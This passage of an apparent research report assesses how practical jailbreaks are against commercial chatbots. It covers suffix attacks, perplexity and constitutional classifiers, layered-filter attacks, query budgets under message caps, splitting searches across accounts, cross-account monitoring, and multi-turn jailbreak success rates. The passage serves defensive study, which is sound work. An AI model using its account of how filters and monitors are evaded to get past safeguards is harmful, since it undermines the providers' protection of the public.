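In *GASP*, Basani and Zhang (2024) generate readable suffixes without access to the target's gradients or log-probabilities. They train one language model to write suffixes, send some of these to the target, and have another model score the replies for harmfulness on 21 questions. A statistical model uses the scores to predict which untried suffixes are worth a query, and they use the results to train the suffix writer further. A language model rated the readability of GASP's prompts at 0.94 on a scale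 from 0 to 1, similar to PAIR's and TAP's and far above GCG's.

Basani and Zhang report success rates of 47% on GPT-4o and 59% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ten attempts allowed per request and both models accessed through a hosted API. The GPT-4o test took 1,723 API requests and cost $2.31. At the cap of 100 messages a day assumed earlier, that many would take about 17 days. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge. On the open model Llama 3-8B, GASP succeeded on 71% of requests according to Basani and Zhang's own judge, but 34% according to StrongREJECT.

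A perplexity filter still catches the original GCG suffixes, but the two papers show that a provider can't rely on suffixes being gibberish. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found the same problem with a different search attack, BEAST, which raised the average perplexity of only nine out of 21 test messages. It concludes that such a filter could be useful alongside other defences but isn't practical on its own.

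### False alarms, and whether providers use these filters

Perplexity filters also block harmless queries. Jain and colleagues found that the windowed version flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, and they called losing one in ten harmless queries untenable.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) used GPT-2, an old and small language model, to score a few short sentences. "This film is good" had a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" had 237, but "This film is goodd", with one extra letter, had 1,045. A perplexity threshold that catches strange suffixes could therefore also flag messages with ordinary typos.

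*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics also naturally have high perplexity. Less common languages are likely to cause false alarms too if the scoring model has seen little of them. The evidence comes from research on detecting machine-written text, where *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) found that GPT-2, trained mostly on English, gave less stable probabilities for other languages. A larger multilingual model would presumably do better, but someone writing in a language with little online text would still be blocked more often than someone writing in English.

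None of the provider documents discussed here reports that a chat product uses a perplexity filter. The Gemini paper reports a test of one on Google's models, against instructions hidden in emails. The filter worked extremely well on an attack that produced unreadable strings and poorly on one that produced readable text. It might also add almost no computation, since a language model computes the necessary probabilities anyway. But the test doesn't show whether Google deployed the filter, and an attacker can't assume that a chat product has one or that it doesn't.

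Jain and colleagues suggest that the provider could pass a strange message to other defences, or use it as one clue in identifying malicious users, instead of blocking it. This would do less harm to ordinary users, because a programmer who pastes an unusual error message would still get an answer.

### How trained classifiers differ

A trained classifier learns from examples which messages and replies are harmful. It responds mainly to what a text is about, so it still has reason to block a harmful request when the suffix is readable. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) compared the two kinds of filter on suffixes whose perplexity overlaps with that of normal instructions. These suffixes had an advantage over GCG's against a perplexity filter, but lost it against an output filter that judged the meaning of the reply. This agrees with Limbach and colleagues' test of AmpleGCG against a filter.

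Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of a server-side filter. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies on both kinds of subject, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them or combine them with known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the original and altered texts. If a new threat appears, it can change the list and generate new examples.

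The original system had an input classifier and the output classifier described above. *Constitutional Classifiers* lists GCG among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates. This fits how GCG works, since its suffix isn't in the reply.

To test an early version of its classifier, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for finding one. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One person seemed to have succeeded, but only because a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

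That version refused far too many harmless requests. In automated tests, an improved version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic on Anthropic's chat product and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### The 2026 version of Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports further tests of the older design, in which attackers found ways through. Some attacks had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. But two attacks that disguised both the request and the reply also made the model less useful to the attacker, cutting Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two scores suggests that someone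 could find an attack that reduces performance less, and the automated search mentioned earlier reduced it much less.

Anthropic's answer was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it, including any suffix. This could hurt the attacker, because the classifier can see that the message looks suspicious, but it could also help, because the suffix might influence the classifier.

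Reading everything twice with a large classifier is expensive, so the final system works in stages:

1. A linear probe watches every exchange while the model writes. It takes the numbers that the chat model has already computed internally, called activations, and turns a weighted sum of them into a probability of harm: p = σ(w · a + b). Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token shouldn't trigger it.
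2. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange. About 5.5% of traffic got this far.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses if the result passes a threshold.

The probe needs little computation because it reuses activations the chat model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

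The table compares four generations of the system. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
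| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues say the final system uses about 40 times less compute, but that is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four. Compared with the older design, it uses about 29 times less. Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the newer version of the older design in this table already refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% comes from running the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. A consumer product can tolerate that rate, one refusal in 2,000, unlike the perplexity filter's one in ten.

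The evidence that the final system is also harder to break is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, their 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The comparison is even less certain because many queries came from the same people trying variations of one idea. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate classifiers, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

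None of these figures measures how often a transferred GCG suffix gets through. The testers were looking for any attack that worked, and they had little reason to use one that the chat model would probably refuse anyway. But the probe should make it harder to prepare a suffix on an open model, because it reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which an outsider can't compute. An attacker would have to hope that some open model represents harmful requests in a similar way.

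### Which subjects the strongest filters cover

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also checks traffic in stages, using a filter that needs little compute to recognise high-risk subjects and one that needs more to examine the exchanges the first picks out. They quote OpenAI's description of the first stage as a "fast, topical classifier model" that decides whether the content is related to biology. A GCG suffix seems poorly suited to evading this check, since the plain request in front of it reveals the subject.

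Cybersecurity has become the other main concern. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI mentions targeted testing of advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities and calls the model's safeguards its strongest to date. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names malicious users as one of two routes to severe cyber harm that its safeguards have to cover. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI isn't giving all users equal access to Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI also says that Astra is substantially more resistant to jailbreaks, but this general claim doesn't show how much of the resistance comes from the model and how much from the filters.

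The constitution for Anthropic's published classifiers covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not harmful requests in general. A request for help with a fraudulent email would still face the model's own refusal, and perhaps other moderation, but there is no reason to expect a weapons classifier to block it.

Many of the success rates reported so far for suffix attacks come from AdvBench, whose requests cover a wide range of harms. Basani and Zhang count 62 about fraud or theft among its 500 or so requests. The strongest filters described here weren't built for those requests, so we can't infer how a suffix would do on fraud from a low success rate on weapons questions. Nor can we infer that a suffix could get instructions for a chemical weapon because it got a chat product to write a scam email.

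Providers have good reasons to concentrate their filters on weapons requests. False alarms on weapons questions affect a few chemists and biologists, while an equally strict fraud filter would affect anyone asking how to recognise a scam or writing a crime story. The harm from a missed weapons request could also be far greater. But this focus means suffix attacks have the best chance of working on subjects where the model's own refusal is the main defence.

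### Attacking the layers one at a time

McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, worked with UK AISI to test whether several layers are as strong together as the earlier multiplication suggests. They built a system from open models, with Qwen3-14B as the chat model and filters before and after it. Several ready-made open filters did badly even against simple attacks. The best filter was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model from Google, prompted with a few examples of what to block.

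The test requests came from ClearHarm, a set of plainly dangerous questions, mostly about weapons. An existing attack that rewrites requests in persuasive language succeeded on none of them, even with 40 attempts allowed for each. The researchers then developed STACK, a staged attack that targets the layers one at a time.

| Attack on the best-defended system | What the attacker could learn from the target | Success rate |
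|---|---|---|
| Existing attack (persuasive rewriting) | Not adapted to the filters | 0% |
| STACK | Which layer stopped each attempt | 71% |
| STACK, prepared on another system | Nothing, during the main search | 33% |

The jump from 0% to 71% supports Nasr and colleagues' case for adaptive attacks, since the existing method was not designed to get past two filters. The filters still helped, because STACK succeeded less often against the full system than persuasive rewriting did against the unprotected model.

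The 33% result is most relevant to suffixes made on open models, because the researchers searched for strings on a substitute system whose scores they could read, then used them on the target. Filters can therefore be vulnerable to transferred attacks, as chat models are. To save time, however, the researchers chose the most promising strings by checking them against the target's individual components, according to the peer-reviewed paper *STACK* (2026). They say that testing complete attacks on the whole system could have served the same purpose, but an attacker would need extra queries for that.

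Neither figure is an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude. McKenzie and colleagues used models that are probably much smaller than those in commercial products, and their filters lacked the extensive training data used for Constitutional Classifiers. But they also let the filters block 15% of harmless requests, a rate no consumer product could accept, and this favoured the defence.

McKenzie and colleagues used an output filter that checked the reply only once it was complete, whereas Anthropic's checks the reply as the model generates it. They say their transferred attack would be ineffective against a streaming filter like this, because the filter would process the harmful text before reaching the string meant to mislead it. Streaming has its own risk, since a user may collect the beginnings of several blocked replies.

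McKenzie and colleagues report that attacks on separate components also revealed weaknesses in the defences of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. This finding makes it harder to dismiss their results as a product of the system they built, but it isn't a success rate against a complete commercial service, and it doesn't involve a chat window.

They advise providers to make every refusal look the same and take the same time, whichever layer caused it, though this also makes mistaken blocks harder for ordinary users to understand. Their other main suggestion, which has no downside for users, is to keep the filter models and any closely related models private, and to make them differ from public models. An attacker who can download a near copy of the filter can use it to search for suffixes on their own computer.

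## Whether an account lasts long enough for an automated search

An attacker who has to search on the chat product itself needs an account that can send enough messages, and three controls make this harder. Message caps apply to every user, whatever they write. Through account enforcement, the provider can warn, restrict or ban a user who breaks its rules, or ask for proof of identity. Batch-level monitoring can detect a search that no single message would reveal, even if the search is spread across several accounts.

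### What the caps allow

OpenAI announced on 6 August 2026 that Free and Go users would get unlimited text chats from the following week, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). As of early November, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* makes this "subject to abuse-prevention safeguards". Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family.

OpenAI limits its strongest models much more tightly. In late October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* listed a limit of 15 messages a month to the Pro models on a Standard seat and 50 a week on a Premium seat. One of those models runs on GPT-6 Astra. The thinking levels in ordinary chat also have limits, but *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* doesn't give the numbers.

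Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for longer tasks and for coding, have separate allowances. Android Authority's *ChatGPT Plus users have annoying limits to slow them down once again* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought back five-hour limits on these products for Plus subscribers in August. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to the much lighter GPT-6 Luna. A weekly limit also applies.

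As of May 2026, Google let Gemini app subscribers send up to 30, 100 or 500 prompts a day to Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the plan, and up to 90, 300 or 1,500 in its Thinking mode. Google may since have dropped these fixed numbers. A list that 9to5Google published in June describes the middle plan's limit only as four times the standard one.

Anthropic's limits are harder to convert into a message count. According to a September 2025 version of Anthropic's *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*, the allowance resets every five hours and depends on message length, attached files and the choice of model. Anthropic also reserves the right to add weekly or monthly caps. In December 2025, the Max plan offered 5 or 20 times as much usage per session as Pro, according to *About Claude's Max Plan Usage*. By the summer of 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had both five-hour and weekly limits, according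 to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026).

### A search on accounts exempt from bans

Boundary Point Jailbreaking (Davies et al., UK AISI, February 2026) provides the best evidence on how many messages a search needs. Its automated search got past two deployed classifiers with no feedback except whether each message was blocked. The table gives the study's figures.

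| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the filter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| Test date | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score on new harmful questions | 25.5%, or 68% with simple follow-up prompting | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 queries per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with simple follow-up prompting | 94.3% |

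The questions were about biological misuse, and the scores measure how much specific technical detail the answers contained. The averages exclude attempts that the filter blocked or the model refused, so they overstate what an attacker would get from a typical single attempt.

The number of queries depends heavily on the filter. Davies and colleagues also attacked a basic filter they made by instructing GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, to answer "block" or "allow". Three runs each took about 25,000 to 30,000 queries, less than a twentieth of the number for Anthropic's system. A much shorter search could therefore succeed against a product with a weak filter.

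The researchers had several advantages over someone with an ordinary chat account. They used the API, where a program can send queries quickly. If the whole search against OpenAI's filter ran on the two days given for the test, it averaged more than 16,000 queries an hour. They had also spent months on the method and had a human-written jailbreak ready for the chat model itself.

Their most important advantage was that the companies had exempted their accounts from bans. UK AISI expects that a provider would probably ban an ordinary account that was flagged so often. The study shows what a search can do if nobody stops it, but doesn't measure how many queries an ordinary account could make before being banned.

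Davies and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publishing. Each company reproduced it with UK AISI's help and began work on specific countermeasures. In preliminary tests, Anthropic found that filters that use the model's internal activations may be harder to attack this way than filters that use text. It also found that training a filter on successful attack strings may help it detect new ones, and that switching at random between two similar filters may make the system more robust.

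It is unclear how well such measures work in practice. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported a high success rate when it tested the method on three Claude models. The companies may have improved their defences since then, but that result is a reason not to assume that they now stop the method.

### Time and money on one account

At an assumed 100 messages an hour, day and night, the search against Anthropic's classifiers would take

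660,000 / 100 = 6,600 hours

or 275 days on one account. The 800,000 queries for OpenAI's filter would take 333 days.

The next table repeats the calculation with published caps. It assumes the same 660,000 queries throughout, but nobody has published a figure for Gemini's filters, and the real number could be much higher or lower.

| Product and plan | Cap | Time for 660,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
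| Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google AI Plus | 30 a day | 60 years |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google AI Pro | 100 a day | 18 years |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google AI Ultra | 500 a day | 3.6 years |
| Gemini Thinking on Google AI Ultra | 1,500 a day | 440 days |
| ChatGPT's Pro models on Business Premium | 50 a week | About 250 years |
| Ordinary text chat on ChatGPT Free | No fixed cap | 76 days at one message every ten seconds |

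On most of these plans, the cap alone makes the search impractical. Ordinary chat on ChatGPT Free has no fixed cap, so the search could finish in weeks or months, and OpenAI has to rely on its abuse safeguards to stop it. But the attack might be less useful there, since a free account reaches only the smallest model and OpenAI may protect that model with a different filter.

The 30,000 queries that were enough against the basic GPT-4.1-nano filter would take 12.5 days at 100 an hour, or 300 days at Gemini's 100 a day. A cap set for ordinary customers therefore protects a strong filter far better than a weak one, which takes fewer queries to beat.

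Money is a much smaller obstacle than time. UK AISI's queries cost about 0.05 cents each on Anthropic's system and 0.03 cents on OpenAI's. Google AI Pro costs $19.99 a month, so the 18 years an attacker would need there would cost about $4,300, which is 13 times Anthropic's API bill.

The largest expense is probably skilled work. A company researcher spent weeks reproducing the attack, even with UK AISI's help, and that time would cost far more than $330 in salary. Davies and colleagues also withheld parts of the method. They watched experienced engineers try to build the attack from the public paper and concluded that this takes substantial further research. Once someone has working software, however, they avoid most of this cost on each later search.

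### When the provider would step in

An automated search through the chat window could break a provider's rules even if every message were harmless. OpenAI's terms for Business users prohibit "automatically or programmatically extracting data", and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* states a similar rule for individual Pro subscribers. A program that sends thousands of messages to learn which ones a filter blocks would probably break these rules.

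OpenAI says it may temporarily restrict an account and will tell the user when it does. A Business user who thinks the restriction is a mistake can contact support, and OpenAI restores access if it finds no violation. OpenAI also says GPT-5.6 may refuse some higher-risk biological and cybersecurity requests or require "additional checks", but it doesn't describe those checks. None of the OpenAI usage-limit pages discussed here gives the number of flagged messages that leads to a restriction.

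OpenAI's suspension of Limbach and colleagues' account shows that a legitimate purpose doesn't always prevent a suspension, but not how quickly the company usually acts.

An automated search could attract attention quickly. Suppose the filter blocks half of an attacker's messages and the provider closes an account after 1,000 blocks. The account would last 2,000 messages, or 20 hours at 100 messages an hour, which is about 0.3% of the search against Anthropic's classifiers.

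An ordinary user would be very unlikely to reach that threshold. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a day would expect about 18 mistaken refusals a year, while the search would produce 50 blocks an hour. The gap would be smaller for a microbiologist or a toxicologist, whose questions resemble dangerous ones and would be refused by mistake more often than average.

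Delays in enforcement would give an attacker only limited help. If the provider reviewed accounts only once a week, the attacker could send 16,800 messages before the first review. That is under 3% of 660,000, but more than half the number needed against the weak GPT-4.1-nano filter.

Bans and caps apply to individual accounts, so an attacker can weaken them by spreading the queries over many accounts. Identity checks make a closed account harder to replace, but they also exclude people who have no suitable documents or don't want to hand them over. Providers can also look for the same search across different accounts.

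### How detection across queries works

Unlike ordinary traffic, a suffix search is repetitive, because the harmful request changes little or not at all and each candidate suffix is a small variation on an earlier one. Many of the messages also come close to the filter's threshold. A provider can look for clusters of similar prompts, an unusually high rate of flagged messages, or links between accounts involved in the same activity.

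Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does much of this while the traffic is arriving. They designed it for cyberattacks in which an attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and gives them to AI agents under different accounts. It handles each request in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor, a language model that sees only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
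2. A second model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. The system compares this embedding, *e*, with the centre, *c*, of each existing group of requests. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, *e* · *c*. The request joins the group with the highest total, or starts a new group if no total is high enough.
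4. If the request is very suspicious, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions, another language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

In the fourth step, several weak signals together can trigger a closer review. The system adds up the highest suspicion scores in the group and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one message needs a score of 0.9 to trigger a review, but a group needs a total of 2. Five similar messages from five accounts, each scoring 0.5, would total 2.5 and trigger a review, although none would have done so alone.

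Comparing each new request with every earlier one would be too slow for a large service, so Brown and colleagues compare it only with the centres of the groups. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests, because the system rarely calls the second language model.

They tested the monitor by hiding attacks in simulated traffic. The detection rate below is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

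| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across conversations helped only moderately in both settings, and detection fell as harmless traffic increased. A real chat product has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues accept that the monitor does not solve the problem and that a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence.

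A later exercise is closer to the jailbreaks discussed here. Over two months, six people using 1,159 user IDs made more than 100,000 attempts to get past successive versions of the monitor. The monitor unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because people reused variations of the same attack in new sessions and under new IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but within a single conversation the rate rose early and then levelled off.

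These jailbreaks disguised an attack as routine work, such as code review, and did not use suffixes. Messages from a suffix search should be easier to group because they are much more alike, but the embedding model might handle gibberish unpredictably. The exercise is encouraging evidence for batch-level monitoring, but it does not provide a detection rate for suffix searches.

A provider can also look for unusual traffic without deciding whether any message is harmful. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch of recent queries, called a window, with queries from normal use. It works on embeddings and uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in its usual form is

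MMD² = similarity within the window + similarity within normal traffic − 2 × similarity between the two

where each similarity is an average over pairs of queries. If the window is just another sample of normal traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose that two normal queries have an average similarity of 0.2, while the near-identical messages of a suffix search have 0.95 among themselves and 0.2 with normal traffic. The result is then 0.95 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.75, which would stand out clearly.

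The detector needs only harmless past queries to set its threshold, so the provider doesn't have to know in advance what an attack looks like. It worked on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, both for single users and for traffic mixed from many users. But the attacks were attempts at model extraction, or copying a model by collecting its answers. Nobody tested the detector on jailbreaks. The 0.75 in the example is only an illustration.

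### False alarms and privacy

The false-alarm rates in Brown and colleagues' tests would be too high for a consumer product. With a rate of 1.47%, a service that has a million harmless conversations a day would refuse something in 14,700 of them. The provider could raise the threshold, but would then catch fewer attacks. It could also use the monitor only to flag conversations for review, without interrupting them, which would work better against a search lasting months than against an attack that needs one message.

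Even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people, because automated searches are rare. Suppose 10 accounts in a million are running one, and a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The provider would get nine real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so it would need other evidence before banning anyone.

People who trigger false alarms would often have ordinary reasons for sending similar messages. An editor might paste in 500 product descriptions with the same instruction, and a chemistry class might ask the same question about toxic gases on the same afternoon. A developer testing a prompt changes a few words at a time, much as a search program does. Brown and colleagues' monitor would not flag the product descriptions, because it also requires signs of harm, but a detector based only on unusual traffic might flag them.

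Monitoring across accounts also intrudes on privacy in a way that a filter on single messages can avoid, because the provider has to keep some record of past messages to connect them with new ones. Brown and colleagues' system stores the most suspicious requests in each group and shows them to a language model that is judging someone else's request. One user's conversation can therefore affect how the system treats another user, possibly without either of them knowing.

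Storing embeddings instead of text would reduce what a reviewer sees, but the provider would still hold information about what people asked. A longer record makes it easier to connect related attempts, but it also keeps more private conversations on file. The loss of privacy matters most to people who ask a chat product medical or legal questions, which may well include subjects that a filter flags.

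For these reasons, monitoring works best when combined with other evidence. Davies and colleagues recommend doing what cybersecurity teams usually do, which is to draw on several sources of data, check some of it immediately and some later, and accept that a few individual attacks will succeed.

### Searches the provider never sees

These controls don't apply to a search run on a surrogate model, because the provider sees only the finished suffix, perhaps in a single message. No cap would stop that message, and one blocked attempt would be weak grounds for a ban.

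The provider gets another chance to catch a suffix if it spreads. When hundreds of people paste the same published string into a chat window, cross-account monitoring can detect the cluster, and the provider can then train its filter on those messages. This does not stop the first uses, or a suffix that its maker keeps private.

An attacker who first trains a surrogate to imitate the target, as in Angell and colleagues' distillation experiments, may be easier to detect. This can take tens of thousands of harmless requests, which a filter for harmful content shouldn't flag, but a detector for model extraction might flag the overall pattern. An attacker who downloads a suitable open model instead doesn't have to send those requests.

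## Which attacks remain practical in a chat window

Hiding the logits makes a token-by-token search impractical, but it doesn't stop jailbreaks that change the whole prompt or steer the conversation. Whether these work in a chat window depends on the model's refusals, the filters around it and how many messages an account can send.

### Hand-written prompts

Someone who writes a jailbreak by hand reads the refusal, guesses what caused it and tries a different framing. Reusing a prompt that already works takes one message, but finding a new one may take dozens, and far more against a well-defended model.

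In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, compares many of the best techniques to "social engineering a rather credulous individual". Almost none of them work alone, so attackers combine several.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured how well such combinations work. They collected 67 building blocks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. FAR.AI tested the attacks through the providers' APIs between late June and mid-July 2026. The 360 test requests covered five areas: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

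| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About 77% of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini, so someone with the same skill would need no more than two or three attempts on average. Even an attacker who combined techniques blindly would find a universal jailbreak about once in 16 attempts on Grok and once in 56 on Gemini. Message caps don't prevent attacks that take so few attempts.

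The counts may be lower in a chat window. Some of the building blocks change the system prompt or insert invented earlier turns, which an API allows and a chat product normally doesn't. This may have affected few attacks, because Timm and colleagues describe each one as a single user message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. Scoring errors probably made the counts too low. In a check against 600 human-labelled replies, the automated judges counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

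FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to find an attack on Grok that worked in every area. However, the technical report's definition of a universal attack requires it to work in only one area. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. Even the weakest of the four models had improved on biology.

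The zero results for Claude and GPT are encouraging, but the test was limited. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, the true share is probably below about 0.3%, but with over 100 million possible combinations, hundreds of thousands could still be universal. FAR.AI also left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies, including GCG, because these searches would have cost too much at this scale. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks.

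Server-side filters are the main barrier to hand-written prompts about subjects the filters cover. A clever framing can change how the chat model interprets a request, but a filter can still recognise dangerous content in the answer. Prompts copied from the internet may also fail because providers patch the ones that circulate widely.

### How long specialists need

UK AISI has tried to measure the same thing in hours of work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Xander Davies described his team's search for universal jailbreaks, which succeeded against every model they tested. They broke one model in about 10 minutes, using a public attack they already knew. Another, released six months later, took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

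The subject of the request mattered almost as much. On one model, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the gap to companies having invested in protecting a narrow set of subjects, which matches what the published filters cover. The gap also explains how a company can truthfully report that a model is robust while users post harmful replies from it.

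Davies calls time a rough metric, and he doesn't say how many messages his team sent or whether they used APIs or chat products. His team were also specialists with two years of practice, so most people would take longer. Still, seven hours at one message a minute is 420 messages, which would take less than five days at the cap of 100 messages a day assumed earlier.

Account enforcement could make a much bigger difference than the cap, since a filter that blocked half of those 420 messages would flag the account over 200 times. In the 10-minute case, the provider might have only a few refusals as evidence. Gleave considers account bans a weak defence for now.

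### Conversations over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker starts with a harmless message and moves towards the forbidden request, or splits the request into smaller questions. Each reply shows how much the model will answer, which is enough for the attacker to choose the next message. The attack typically takes five to ten messages.

Conley and Chang (2026) tested this for Cisco on 15 closed models in *Proprietary Problems*. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, grouped into 1,456 conversations. The table shows the success rates for six of the models.

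| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Most of the models that looked safe against single messages did worse over several turns. The attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose ninefold. But the rate fell sharply for Nova 2 Lite and Amazon's two other models, so longer conversations don't always help an attacker. The two kinds of test were also built differently, so some of each change may come from the choice of requests.

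These rates cover much more than requests for dangerous information. Multi-turn attempts to extract a system prompt and to produce branded content each succeeded more than 40% of the time. Of 54 attempts to get bomb threats, 3.7% succeeded. A chat product that fails many of these tests might still protect weapons information well.

The tests used APIs, and Conley and Chang say the results don't cover products with their own system prompts and content filters. Their prompts were chosen partly for being hard to resist, so the rates are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

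Cisco also sells protection against such attacks. In a blog post on the study, Cisco concludes that the security perimeter has to move outside the model, and names Cisco AI Defense among the products that can use the findings. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication, although FAR.AI, a nonprofit, also found that Grok and Gemini models were much easier to break than Claude and GPT models.

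*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report about a test closer to the main concern. Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The product names don't show whether the researchers used the apps or the APIs. The article's headline also gives a success rate of 88%, but that figure matches the May result for Grok 4.1 Fast across all kinds of requests, so it should not be read as a success rate for biological weapons on the three products.

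There is also some evidence from real attackers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes prompt histories that hackers accidentally left exposed online and that Cisco's Talos group studied. The hackers easily got past the guardrails of mostly closed models. But the histories came from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, most of which are coding tools, where a request to write software looks routine. This makes the histories better evidence about cybercrime than about chat windows in general.

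The biggest barrier to multi-turn attacks is a filter that reads the output or the whole conversation. Each message can look harmless on its own, but an answer useful to the attacker usually has to contain the harmful content. Message caps hardly matter, but bans matter more if the attacker has to start many conversations before one succeeds.

### Random variations of one prompt

Best-of-N jailbreaking makes small random changes to the characters of a prompt, sends each version and stops at the first harmful reply. It doesn't need logits because it never compares versions to find the better one. As calculated earlier, distinguishing a suffix that works 1% of the time from one that works 2% of the time takes about 2,300 replies per suffix. Getting a single success at a 1% success rate takes about 100 attempts on average.

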